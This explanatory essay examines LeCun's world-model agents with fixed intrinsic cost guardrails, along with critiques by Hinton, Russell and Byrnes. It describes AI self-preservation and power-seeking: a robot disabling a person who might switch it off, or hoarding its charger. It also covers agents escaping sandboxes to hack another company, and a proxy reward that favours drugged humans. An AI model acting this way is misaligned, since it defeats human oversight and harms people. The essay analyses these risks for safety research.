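# Hardwired intrinsic costs as a safety guarantee for AI agents that plan with a world model

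## How an agent with a fixed cost module works

A hardwired intrinsic cost is a fixed function inside an artificial agent that takes a description of a situation and returns one number, which is higher the worse the situation is for the agent. Training may change nearly everything else in the agent, but it never changes this function. Before acting, the agent predicts where various courses of action would lead, adds up the costs along each, and carries out the one with the lowest total. Engineers who want the agent to avoid fire or keep its battery charged add a term for fire or low charge to the cost function, and the agent then works out how to keep the total low.

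The best-known design of this kind comes from Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. LeCun (2022), then chief AI scientist at Meta, described a complete agent built around such a function in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He does not claim to have been first with the separate ideas in it. He notes that control engineers have predicted a machine's next state and chosen its actions accordingly since the 1950s, a method called model-predictive control. He is now executive chairman of AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs, which had recently raised over $1 billion to develop the approach, Brown University (2026) reported in April.

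LeCun holds that such agents would be safe by design. That depends on whether a fixed cost function can keep governing an agent as its world model and its ability to search for plans change.

A kitchen robot might have to carry a knife from a drawer to a chopping board while two people cook in the same room. Its designers want it to deliver the knife without anyone getting cut.

### The modules

LeCun divides the agent into six modules. *Perception* uses a neural network to turn readings from cameras and other sensors into a latent state, a list of numbers that describes the current state of the world. The robot's latent state must encode where the knife is, where the cooks are and which way they are moving. The network learns its own encoding during training, so a single number need not represent any one of these facts.

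The *world model* takes a latent state and an imagined action and predicts the next latent state. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika (2026) liken its use to a virtual experiment in which one starts from some state of the world, imagines an intervention, and looks at the predicted result. Engineers train the world model largely on video to predict the next latent state rather than the next pixels, and it learns to drop details that no one could forecast, such as ripples on a pond. Much still remains uncertain, such as whether a cook will step back from the stove or stay put, so the world model takes an extra input whose different values yield different plausible futures. The agent can then look for actions with a low average cost over those futures, or for actions that also keep the spread of costs small.

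The *cost module* computes a single number, which LeCun calls energy and describes as the agent's level of discomfort. Its fixed part, the intrinsic cost, scores how bad a state is at that instant, and its trainable part, the critic, predicts future intrinsic cost. Both parts take only a latent state as input, which comes from perception or, for an imagined future, from the world model.

The *planner*, which LeCun calls the actor, searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted total cost. The *short-term memory* stores past, present and predicted states together with their intrinsic costs. The *configurator* sets up the other modules for the task at hand. When someone asks for the knife, it tunes perception to pick out knives and adjusts the weight of each cost. LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of his proposal and leaves open how it could learn to break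 a complex task into subgoals.

All six modules are differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a slight change in an action would raise or lower the cost by tracing the effect backwards from the cost through the world model to the action. LeCun intends this signal for learning as well as planning, and he names perception as one of the modules it passes through.

### One planning episode

LeCun calls deliberate planning "Mode-2", after the slow, effortful "System 2" in the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of human thought. He sets out an episode in seven steps. For the robot at the drawer, they go like this:

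1. Perception encodes the scene as a latent state s[0], and the cost module computes and stores the cost of that state.
2. The planner proposes a sequence of actions a[0], …, a[T]: grip the knife, lift it, turn, walk to the board, set it down.
3. The world model predicts the state after the first action, takes that prediction as its new starting point, predicts the state after the next action, and so on. In symbols, s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
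4. The cost module scores each predicted state, and the sum of the scores, F = Σ C(s[t]), is the predicted cost of the whole plan.
5. The planner changes the actions so as to lower F. It may go round steps 2 to 5 many times before it settles.
6. The robot carries out the first action of the best plan, or the first few.
7. The memory stores the states and their costs, and the robot starts again from a new look at the scene.

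The robot replans after every action or two, so the later steps of its plan do not have to be accurate. If a cook moves into its path, the next planning episode starts from a latent state that includes her, as long as the perception module has detected her.

How the planner improves a plan in step 5 depends on the problem. When the cost changes smoothly with the actions, as with the angle of a wrist, the planner can use the slope of the cost to find adjustments that lower it. A choice between going left or right round the table has no such slope, so LeCun uses older methods such as tree search, in which the planner explores branching options and prunes the bad ones. He acknowledges that the optimisation may be very difficult in practice.

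Long tasks require planning at several levels. A high-level plan for the robot might be "have the knife in hand, then be at the board". Each of these high-level "actions" is a condition for the level below to satisfy. A separate cost at that lower level measures how far the condition is from being met, and the lower level searches for arm and leg movements that reduce this cost.

Much of this loop already runs on real robots. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a robot system that starts from an image of the desired end result and encodes it as a latent state. Its planner samples random action sequences, uses the world model to predict where each would end, and scores each by its distance from the goal, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted latent state and the goal state. It then refines the sequences with the cross-entropy method, which keeps the best candidates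 and samples new ones near them. The robot executes one action and replans. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the video network was pretrained on more than a million hours of internet video and then needed fewer than 62 hours of unlabelled robot video to become a world model that takes actions as input. The survey also reports that the system planned for real Franka robot arms with no reward and no training on the particular tasks. The system's only cost is the distance to the goal, with no term for pain, low charge or people standing nearby, so it supports the planning half of LeCun's design but does not test the intrinsic cost.

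### The cost equations

LeCun's cost for a state s is a sum of two sums:

$$C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)$$

$$IC(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i \, IC_i(s) \qquad TC(s) = \sum_{j=1}^{l} v_j \, TC_j(s)$$

C(s) is the total cost of state s, IC(s) is the intrinsic cost, and TC(s) is the trainable cost, which the critic outputs. The intrinsic cost consists of k functions, IC₁ to IC_k, each of which gives the agent one drive, such as avoiding heat. The critic consists of l functions, TC₁ to TC_l. The weights u_i and v_j determine how much each function counts in the total.

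As an invented example, let IC₁ measure how close a blade comes to a person, IC₂ how far the battery runs down, and TC₁ how far the knife still is from the board. Set u₁, the weight on IC₁, to 5 and the other two weights to 1. The direct route squeezes past a cook and scores 2 on IC₁, 1 on IC₂ and 3 on TC₁, summed over the whole path, for a total of 5·2 + 1 + 3 = 14. The route round the table scores 0, 2 and 6, for a total of 8, so the robot goes round. If u₁ were 1, the totals would be 6 and 8, and the robot would take the direct route.

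The word "immutable" in LeCun's paper therefore applies to only part of IC(s). Each function IC_i stays as its designers wrote it, but the configurator changes the weights u_i so that the agent can attend to different subgoals at different times. LeCun wants this adjustment of the intrinsic cost kept simple. More elaborate control, he writes, could make the agent's basic drives hard to control, including "cost terms that implement safety guardrails". He allows the configurator to change the critic much more freely.

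In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards that usually come from the environment, and it finds out an action's reward by taking the action. In their lecture notes *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, Dawid and LeCun (2023) stress that an agent with a cost module already has its cost function. It can predict the cost of swinging a knife near someone's arm without swinging it.

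In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) later split the cost into a task objective, which measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal, and guardrail objectives, which he defined as immutable terms that ensure safety. In his diagrams, the task cost applies to the final state of a plan, while the guardrail costs apply to every state along the way. This division suits the robot, because the knife has to reach the board only once but has to stay clear of people the whole time. As in 2022, the planner looks for the action sequence that minimises the objectives. In the lecture, it can also plan for the worst case among the predicted futures instead of the average one.

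### What the intrinsic cost contains, and why it is fixed

LeCun proposes that a robot's intrinsic cost should rise when its limbs are under excessive force, when its surroundings pose electrical, chemical or heat hazards, when it uses a lot of power and when its battery is low. He calls these the machine's "pain", "hunger" and "instinctive fears", and the quotation marks are his. The cost should also rise near fire and when the agent is "wielding dangerous tools". The kitchen robot would therefore incur a cost for every moment it held the knife, and would pick it up only if the task term outweighed that cost.

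Other terms push the agent to act. A legged robot gets a low cost for standing up, so that it learns to walk. Social terms would make the agent seek human company, find people's praise rewarding and find their pain unpleasant, which LeCun compares to empathy in social animals. He also lists the joy of nearby humans as a source of low cost. Terms that favor curiosity and actions with a visible effect lead the agent to try many things, which gives its world model more varied experience to learn from. LeCun and Manyika describe a form of curiosity in which the agent estimates how reliable each of its predictions is, tries the actions whose outcomes it is unsure of, and corrects its world model if it guessed wrong.

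Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a preview published four months before the position paper, lists damage to the agent and "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints" as examples of immediate discomfort. The same sum therefore includes both rules and feelings. None of these documents gives a formula for any of the terms, so whoever builds the agent has to choose the functions.

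LeCun prefers objectives to explicit instructions on engineering grounds. A programmer could write out exactly what the robot should do when a person comes within a metre, but the script fails as soon as something unexpected happens. A cost on holding a blade near people takes less work to write, and it lets the robot stop, lower the blade or go another way, depending on the circumstances.

He gives one sentence of reasoning for why neither learning nor outside interference may alter the intrinsic cost. The agent could otherwise suffer "a kind of behavioral collapse" or an "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He does not explain how either would happen. Elsewhere in the paper, he uses "collapse" for when a trainable energy function becomes flat, giving nearly the same value to every input, and an analogous failure is easy to imagine here. If training could alter the intrinsic cost,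 it could lower the cost by flattening the function, without improving the situation of the agent or the people around it.

### How the critic learns

The agent plans only a limited number of steps ahead, and running the world model for longer takes a lot of computation. The critic estimates from a single state how much intrinsic cost will come after those steps.

Its training data come from the short-term memory. During planning episodes the agent stores triplets there, each made up of a time τ, the state s_τ at that time and the intrinsic cost IC(s_τ) of that state. Some of the states are ones that the agent perceived and others are ones that it only imagined. To train the critic, the agent retrieves an old state s_τ together with the intrinsic cost of a state that came later by some interval δ, and adjusts the critic to shrink the squared error between the two:

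$$\lVert IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau) \rVert^2$$

Suppose the robot once reached across a lit burner and, three seconds later, its heat sensors drove the intrinsic cost up. Training teaches the critic to predict that high cost from the state before the reach. The critic then returns a high value for similar states, so the planner avoids them without simulating the burn. LeCun also mentions more refined training targets, such as a sum of future costs that gives less weight to distant ones. He likens the intrinsic cost to pain and hunger, and the critic to fear and elation, which are emotions that anticipate an outcome.

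The configurator can also direct the critic to a subgoal, so that one of the TC_j measures, say, whether the knife is on the board yet. LeCun also allows the agent to watch experts, infer what they seem to be optimising and add that to the critic as a new term. Dawid and LeCun see the critic as the place where culture, norms and other people influence the agent. The trainable half therefore holds forecasts of the fixed half, the current task, and what the agent has learned from others about how to behave.

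### Acting without planning

Planning is slow, and it occupies the whole agent because the single world model can serve only one task at a time. LeCun therefore adds a reactive mode, "Mode-1", in which a trained network called the policy module maps the latent state directly to an action, a[0] = A(s[0]). The agent doesn't predict outcomes or compare costs before acting. The cost module still scores the present state and stores the result in memory, but that score doesn't affect the choice of action.

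The policy module can learn from the planner. The agent first plans a good action sequence, and training then adjusts the policy module until its output for each state is close to the planned action. LeCun describes this as compiling a skill, much as a driver learns with experience to steer without thinking about every turn of the wheel. Several policy modules can run at once, each for its own set of tasks. The planner can also save time by starting from their output and improving it. A policy module can also be trained by direct supervision to copy a human teacher.

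A robot that has carried knives a thousand times may therefore carry the next one in reactive mode. The intrinsic cost then affects how the robot moves its arm only because it shaped the plans from which the policy module learned.

### When a fixed cost is binding

Checking that a function is unaltered is much easier than checking that it still does its job. A fixed cost is *binding* if it still determines what the agent does and still penalises what its designers meant it to penalise. To be binding, a cost must meet three conditions, and it can fail any of them without a change to its code.

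The cost must reflect the true situation, but its only input is a latent state produced by trainable networks. If perception misses a child behind the counter, or the world model predicts that a cook will stand still when she is about to turn round, the latent state represents an empty path and the blade term is low.

The fixed cost also has to determine the action. The robot may represent the cook perfectly and score the danger correctly, but still pass too close to her because the other terms in the sum were larger, or because it was acting in reactive mode, without comparing plans.

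The cost also has to penalise what its designers meant it to penalise. Suppose they wanted nobody to get cut, but wrote a term based only on the distance between the nearest person and any blade in the robot's gripper. The robot sees a child and gives the term enough weight, but still puts the knife down on the edge of the counter, within the child's reach, because the term returns zero when there is no blade in the gripper.

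## The case that hardwired costs make an agent safe by construction

When LeCun's agent plans, it chooses the action whose predicted consequences have the lowest cost among the alternatives it considered. Whoever writes the cost function therefore decides what counts as a good plan, even in situations nobody foresaw. If the function assigns a high cost to bringing a blade near a person, that cost still applies when a kitchen robot is given a job it was never trained for.

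LeCun gave his fullest statement of the argument in July 2025, in a public conversation with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). He said an agent of his design "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails", and so the architecture would be "safe by construction". He added that somebody still has to design or train the objectives and guardrails so that the agent does nothing intrinsically dangerous. He called this "not a solved problem", though he thinks it is feasible. His claim is therefore that if engineers supply good guardrails, the architecture will make the agent keep to them.

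Even the conditional claim applies only to the planner. In the reactive mode of the 2022 design, the robot acts without comparing costs, so LeCun would have to restrict or drop that mode before saying the robot "can do nothing else".

### The contrast with language models

LeCun mainly contrasts agents with hardwired costs with large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which write by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) without using an explicit cost function. He told Thompson that a language model's objective comes from the user's prompt, and that a prompt is a very weak specification because its effect depends entirely on how the developers trained the model.

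Much of that training uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun explains that the model produces many outputs, people rate them, and training adjusts the model to favour the good ones. Experts also write example answers for it to learn from. LeCun objects that neither method can cover enough of the possible questions, because their number is infinite and developers can fine-tune a model only on the common ones. On the many unusual prompts that remain, he says, a system that had seemed smart produces nonsense.

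Suppose engineers trained the kitchen robot by showing it thousands of scenes with knives and people and rewarding it for keeping its distance. If none of those scenes resembled a plumber lying on the floor with his head in the cupboard under the sink, nobody could be sure what the robot would do in that situation. LeCun's planner needs no such example, because the blade term depends only on how far the blade is from a person.

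The robot still has to recognise a pair of legs as a person, and its world model has to predict where the knife will go. Both abilities are learned, so they can fail in rare situations that training didn't cover, even though the rule itself doesn't change. Hardwiring the rule still helps, because any video of people can help to train perception, whereas examples of correct behaviour are scarce and expensive. A better detector of people also improves every rule that mentions them.

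LeCun has also offered a mathematical argument. In a lecture at MIT in July 2023, LeCun supposed that each token a language model writes has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

and it shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. With e at one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 5,000 tokens less than 1% of the time. LeCun concluded that no one can make such models factual or non-toxic, that they are "not controllable", and that nothing short of a major redesign would fix this.

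The formula holds only if an error is equally likely at every step, whatever came before, and no later step can repair it. In practice, models often make a slip and correct it a few lines later. The formula also makes a long correct proof nearly impossible, yet by October 2026 LeCun himself was telling an audience in Seoul that AI can prove mathematical theorems and pass professional exams, according to a Chinese report of the event, 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026).

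He partly answers this when speaking to Manyika, where he distinguishes "pure" language models from newer systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best. He accepts that this is a form of search. The distinction lets him keep the formula for pure language models, but it also makes today's agents more like his own, since both now search and score. His design still differs because it scores predicted states of the world, and does so partly with functions that training cannot alter.

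### How the claim grew

LeCun claimed much less in his 2022 position paper, where he mentioned safety guardrails only in passing. He wrote that the design of the intrinsic cost "determines the nature of the agent's behavior", which is a much weaker claim than saying the behaviour will be safe.

A year later, in the MIT lecture, LeCun wrote "Costs minimization gives guarantees" on a slide about a chatbot. The chatbot would encode the user's question as a latent state. A planner would search for a latent representation of an answer that keeps a task cost and three guardrail costs low, and a language model would then turn that representation into words. LeCun said the guardrails could control factuality, toxicity and style, and he wrote that the system would need no RLHF.

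This guarantees less than the slide suggests. A planner that minimises a sum of costs picks the answer with the lowest total it can find, and that answer may be toxic, just as the kitchen robot squeezed past the cook when the weight on its blade term was too low. Raising the weight on toxicity prevents this only if engineers raise it far enough. LeCun told Thompson that the agent pursues its objective "subject to" the guardrails. In mathematics, that phrase introduces a condition every solution must meet, but his 2022 equations contain no such condition and only add terms to the sum.

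The chatbot poses a further difficulty because its guardrail has to measure toxicity, for which nobody has a formula. Engineers would presumably train a network on examples of toxic and harmless text and then freeze it. LeCun seems to expect something like this, since he spoke to Thompson of how to "design or train" guardrails, and at MIT he listed learning the cost modules from observed behaviour among the unsolved problems. Freezing the network prevents it from drifting, but it learned from examples, so an unusual insult may still get past it, just as an unusual prompt gets past a fine-tuned language model. His argument is strongest for guardrails like the distance between a blade and a person, which engineers can write down without any examples of good behaviour.

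In a Harvard lecture in March 2024, LeCun said that advanced machine intelligence requires systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He also placed guardrail costs at every level of a hierarchical plan. In his example, an agent in an office at New York University has to get to Paris. The top level plans to reach the airport, and the levels below plan how to get down to the street and into a taxi. If only the top level had guardrails, "be at the airport" might seem harmless even if the level below planned to save time by having the agent run across a motorway. Separate costs at each level are meant to prevent this.

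LeCun has said less about how engineers would find the right guardrails. At MIT he proposed solving the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue what people actually want, through "trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems". A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. He added that people already have long experience designing objectives for humans and "superhuman entities", and that they call this law making.

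Lawmakers amend laws when people find loopholes, but LeCun wants the intrinsic cost protected from outside changes as well as from learning. Designers can fix loopholes under that rule only by revising the cost from one version of the agent to the next, while leaving it fixed within each agent. The safety of any given agent then depends on how many loopholes its designers found before they released it.

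LeCun told Thompson that an AI system will be about as unlikely to do something dangerous to people as the next jetliner one boards is to blow up, because engineers will refine the details as they spent decades refining jet engines. Thompson objected that aviation is among the most regulated industries, while AI has almost no regulation. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driving assistance already has to pass careful testing and get official authorisation, and that chatbots don't have to because their risk of major harm is small. He also expects progress to be gradual, with machines reaching the level of a rat or a cat before that of a human, so engineers will have time to learn.

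The process in the jetliner comparison works, but jetliners' low accident rate comes from an enormous number of flights. No planner with hardwired guardrails has a comparable record, so LeCun's figure is a forecast. The gradual approach also helps only to the extent that a rat-level machine fails in the same ways as a machine that can outthink its designers.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, is much more worried about AI than LeCun, but he has proposed a remedy that sounds similar. At a Las Vegas conference in August 2025, he argued that any smart AI agent will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*. Both are useful for almost any task. An agent that has been switched off, for example, cannot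 finish its work. Hinton knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother. He therefore wants developers to give AI systems "maternal instincts", so that they care about people and protect them.

LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was offering a simplified version of what he himself had been saying for years. He wanted engineers to hardwire AI systems so that they could act only to pursue goals people set, and only within guardrails, according to midian182 in *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. He considers submission to humans and empathy the most important guardrails, but would also include many simple, low-level ones. His examples in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* are not running people over and not swinging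 an arm around near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. He compared all of these guardrails to instincts that evolution has hardwired into animals.

LeCun and Hinton agree that engineers should build concern for people into the machine, but disagree about who should be in charge. LeCun puts submission to humans at the top of his list, and had already said at MIT that objective-driven systems "will be made subservient to humans". Hinton says that keeping humans dominant is "not going to work", because AI systems will be much smarter than people and will find ways around whatever constrains them. His model is a mother with her baby, whom she looks after but does not obey and often overrules.

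LeCun and Hinton also give different reasons why the instinct would last. LeCun's agent keeps its guardrails because it cannot change them. Hinton expects AI mothers to keep theirs by choice. Rogelberg quotes him as saying that "most of them won't want to get rid of the maternal instinct", because they would not want people to die. Hinton's version doesn't require the instinct to be unchangeable, but it does require the instinct to be right from the beginning, because an agent that cared about people in a slightly wrong way would have the same reason to resist correction.

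In LeCun's design, the guardrails are part of what the planner minimises, so the agent has no separate goals that would give it a reason to get around them. This is meant to answer the objection that a smarter agent will find a way past its guardrails, which assumes that its goals conflict with them. I think this is the strongest point in LeCun's favour, and it explains why he finds talk of AI takeover so unconvincing (he also argues that intelligence brings no wish to dominate). But it assumes that a low guardrail cost and a safe outcome always go together. If a plan lowers this cost without making anyone safer, the planner will prefer that plan, even if the agent has no hostile goals.

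LeCun compares hardwired costs to parental instincts, which as a side effect also lead humans and many other species to protect and befriend helpless or cute creatures of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat. He means this as an encouraging sign of how far a hardwired drive can reach. It also suggests that the drive responds to a helpless or cute appearance rather than to whether the creature is one's own child.

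### The break-outs of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, without anyone directing them to. Asked about this and other recent incidents in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun called them "totally preventable" and blamed poor human oversight and poor design. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He described the sandboxes around them as "leaky and horribly designed" and said many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

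He said much the same in Seoul eleven days after the interview appeared, this time about AI-related attacks on South Korean financial firms. According to 金融界, he again blamed faulty sandboxes, along with a lack of security expertise at the companies that deploy agents. He also granted that users can get language models to break their safety rules with carefully chosen prompts, and that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain the models completely. He said objective-driven systems should do better because they would check safety constraints before acting, but admitted that building them is not simple.

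LeCun sounds more relaxed in a Korean account of the same event, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He says there that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. The two reports are compatible if fine-tuning makes dangerous behaviour rarer without ruling it out. That position is sensible but milder than the one he took at MIT, where he called such models uncontrollable.

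The remark that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" helps LeCun answer one worry, that the agents had developed aims of their own. If the remark is true, their behavior can be explained without such aims, and the remedy is to build better sandboxes and give more careful instructions.

LeCun proposes to build agents that do exactly what people ask, so describing OpenAI's agents that way works against his case for objective-driven AI. If the description is right, faithfully pursuing a goal led those agents to break into another company's systems, and all the safety has to come from the guardrails. OpenAI had its own barrier, the sandbox, but its engineers failed to foresee how the agents would get out. Engineers will also have to write LeCun's guardrails, and they could make the same kind of mistake.

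He could reply that a sandbox only blocks an action, while a guardrail cost counts against any plan that includes it. An agent with a high cost on intrusion would not look for a way past the sandbox. This is an advantage, provided that the cost function detects an intrusion when the world model predicts one.

The remark is also hard to reconcile with two things LeCun had said before. He had told Thompson that language models do not really have objectives, and an agent without an objective can hardly do exactly what someone asked. He had also said he planned to solve the alignment problem by testing systems in sandboxes. If the sandboxes at a leading lab are this easy to escape, trial and error is riskier than he made it sound in 2023, at least until somebody builds better ones. He evidently believes that competent security engineers could build them.

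Hinton describes the agents in almost the same words but draws the opposite conclusion. In September 2026 he said, "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them," and added that their main concern is not people's well-being (quoted in Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He fears that an agent may develop subgoals that make it want to get rid of people, even if no one gave it a harmful task. The two agree that the agents pursue the goals people give them, but disagree about whether engineers can list in advance everything an agent must not do on the way to its goal.

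### What exists so far

LeCun now has a company, AMI Labs, where he can try this. He told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in November 2025 that he was leaving, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). AMI Labs is building world models instead of bigger chatbots, using a method he calls JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), which trains one network to encode observations as latent states and another to predict later latent states from earlier ones. LeCun expects the results to matter most for robots and factories, where a mistake can injure someone. 金融界 cautions that the technology is still under development and has not yet been shown to predict and plan reliably in complicated real settings.

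Much of the safety argument was still theoretical when LeCun first made it. In 2023 he told the MIT audience that his group was working on learning from video, dialogue systems that plan their answers, and hierarchical planning for toy problems. He named no separate project on guardrails. He listed planning with inaccurate world models as an unsolved problem, along with preventing bad plans in parts of the space where the world model is uncertain. Both problems affect safety because a guardrail cost can only score the future that the world model predicts.

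V-JEPA 2, the 2025 system that plans for real robot arms, uses a cost that measures only distance to the goal and has no safety term. Two action sequences that lead to the same predicted end state therefore have the same cost, even if one brushes past somebody's hand on the way.

To test whether a guardrail would hold, engineers would have to add one to a planner of this kind and give the robot tasks in which the quickest way to the goal is dangerous. They could then measure how often the robot chose the slower way, and whether that changed when they let it search for longer or trained its world model on new data. V-JEPA 2's latent state may not represent the distance from the knife to the nearest person as a single number, so engineers would also have to train a model to estimate that distance from the latent state before they could hardwire the blade term.

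## The objection that nobody knows what to write into the cost

LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to respond to the joy and pain of nearby people as well as to measurable things like their distance from a blade, but nobody has a formula for joy or pain. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made this gap the basis of his criticism of the design in his May 2023 post, *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

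Byrnes accepts the architecture because he thinks the human brain works in much the same way. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his view that the brain has two systems: a learning system that learns from experience over a lifetime, and a mostly hardwired "steering subsystem" that supplies the goals and rewards directing that learning. In a machine, the intrinsic cost would serve as the steering subsystem. Byrnes therefore agrees with LeCun that a small fixed function can shape nearly everything a learning agent comes to want, which is why he worries about what goes into it.

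In the discussion under the post, Byrnes reduced his case to two claims: that an AI built from the hints in LeCun's paper would "almost definitely" want to kill people, and that nobody has a better proposal that gives strong reason to believe otherwise. The second claim is easier to defend because it depends only on whether anyone has produced a cost function that meets that standard, and LeCun grants that the problem is unsolved. The first requires an argument about what the agent would do, which Byrnes begins with three of the drives on LeCun's list.

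### Hunger, pain and curiosity

The two subgoals that worry Hinton, staying alive and getting more control, help with almost any goal. So does keeping one's goals unchanged. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates it with a robot sent for coffee, which can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off.

Byrnes applies the idea to hunger, pain and curiosity. If an agent with a cost on low charge predicts that people may not recharge it, it has a reason to sweet-talk them into doing so or, better still, to make sure it never has to ask. If it predicts that people may hurt it or fail to protect it from harm, a cost on pain gives it a reason to reduce their power over it. An agent with a curiosity term has a similar reason to get free of people who give it dull work.

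He thinks deleting the three terms would not help much. Curiosity may be essential for the agent to learn anything, and even a harmless goal such as designing a better solar cell makes power and resources useful. He also thinks treating AIs well may not be enough. Human employees get hungry and bored too and are mostly pleasant to work with, but they also have drives towards kindness and fairness. Someone with hunger, pain and curiosity but no kindness may cooperate only while it benefits them.

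LeCun had answered this kind of worry four years earlier. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence alone does not produce a wish to dominate. In their view, animals dominate each other because of a survival instinct, which AI never acquired because it never had to evolve.

Russell replied in an online thread, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). He described a toy problem in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee, a person may switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. If the chance of being switched off is p and the coffee is worth 1, pressing the button raises the expected reward from 1 − p to 1. The best plan therefore includes pressing it however small p is, even without a survival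 instinct.

The result assumes that pressing the button adds nothing to the robot's cost. If pressing it adds c, the best plan includes it only when p is greater than c. Zador made roughly this point when he objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. LeCun wanted to make c large on purpose. He said people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguard terms, and compared doing so to building cars without brakes. He also pointed out that the robot's interest in self-preservation ends once it has delivered the coffee.

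A battery is a harder test, because keeping it charged is a job that never ends. Suppose the kitchen robot's cost rises by 10 for each night its battery goes flat, and there is a 2% chance on any night that the staff forget to plug it in. The robot could carry the charger off to a corner where it can always plug itself in, at a one-off cost of 1 in effort and power. A planner that looks N nights ahead takes the charger when

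$$N \, q \, L > c$$

where q is the chance that the staff forget, L the cost of a flat battery and c the cost of taking the charger. For one night, the left side is 0.2 and the robot leaves the charger alone. For thirty nights it is 6, and the robot takes it. Nobody has changed the battery term. The robot merely looks further ahead, which is what LeCun's critic is for.

A robot that takes a charger into a corner is only a nuisance. Engineers could prevent this by adding a cost for taking chargers, but the robot might then hide the extension lead or play on the cooks' sympathy. A general penalty on a robot gaining control over its own electricity supply would cover all these cases, if somebody could write it as a function of the world model's latent states.

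However, the battery term does not by itself give the robot a reason to resist being switched off. If the cost function scores a switched-off robot with a full battery as comfortable, the robot loses nothing by being switched off. The reason to stay on comes from terms the robot can satisfy only while running, such as a cost for an unfinished task or a reward for company or new experience. LeCun's paper allows for such rewards as negative costs. Byrnes's three drives therefore differ more than he suggests, and a designer could remove some of the danger by choosing the form of each term carefully.

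LeCun also argued in 2019 that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives. His evidence was that orangutans, which are not social animals, show no urge to dominate. But orangutans may have little to gain from dominating each other. In a planner that minimises total cost, a subgoal carries exactly as much weight as the cost the planner predicts it will save. Control of the charger is worth 6 over thirty nights, and whether that is weak depends on the other terms in the cost. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, the AI researcher Alex Turner complains that everyone in the thread missed the right question, which is how probable it is that seeking power is the best plan, given the objectives the agent is likely to have.

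Parts of LeCun's 2019 position are also hard to reconcile with his later design. He said in 2019 that machines would be much easier to control than people because engineers could modify their intrinsic objectives directly. He gave the example of Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks when that turned out badly. Russell answered that this proved his own point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun's 2022 design, however, does not allow the intrinsic cost to be modified from outside. It also includes "hunger" and "pain" in that cost, although a magazine passage he posted in the 2019 thread reported him telling the BBC that robots would not be built with hunger or self-preservation.

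### A social drive made from a frozen network

The terms meant to make the agent kind have to outweigh all this. LeCun describes them in a few phrases, such as low cost "when perceiving joy in nearby humans". Byrnes tried to work out how an engineer would code them, and said he would revise his criticism if LeCun had something else in mind.

In his reconstruction, engineers first record video while the robot does whatever it likes, perhaps flailing at random. They pay people to rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether nearby humans are feeling joy, whether the robot is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether a human is in pain. The ratings r₁ to r₅ are then combined into one score, with pain counting against it:

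$$S = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + w_3 r_3 + w_4 r_4 - w_5 r_5$$

The engineers train a neural network to predict S from any frame, freeze its weights, and install it in the intrinsic cost, where a high S lowers the total cost. Byrnes calls the result the Prosociality Score Model.

He then imagines people strapped to beds on endless morphine and heroin drips, so delirious that they keep thanking the AI for leaving the drip on. With all weights at 1, the scene scores 10 on each of the first four questions and 1 on pain, for a total of 39, the highest possible. An ordinary kitchen, where the cooks are fairly cheerful, one has a sore back and nobody is praising the robot, might score 18. The network predicted the ratings correctly, but the five questions were the wrong ones to ask.

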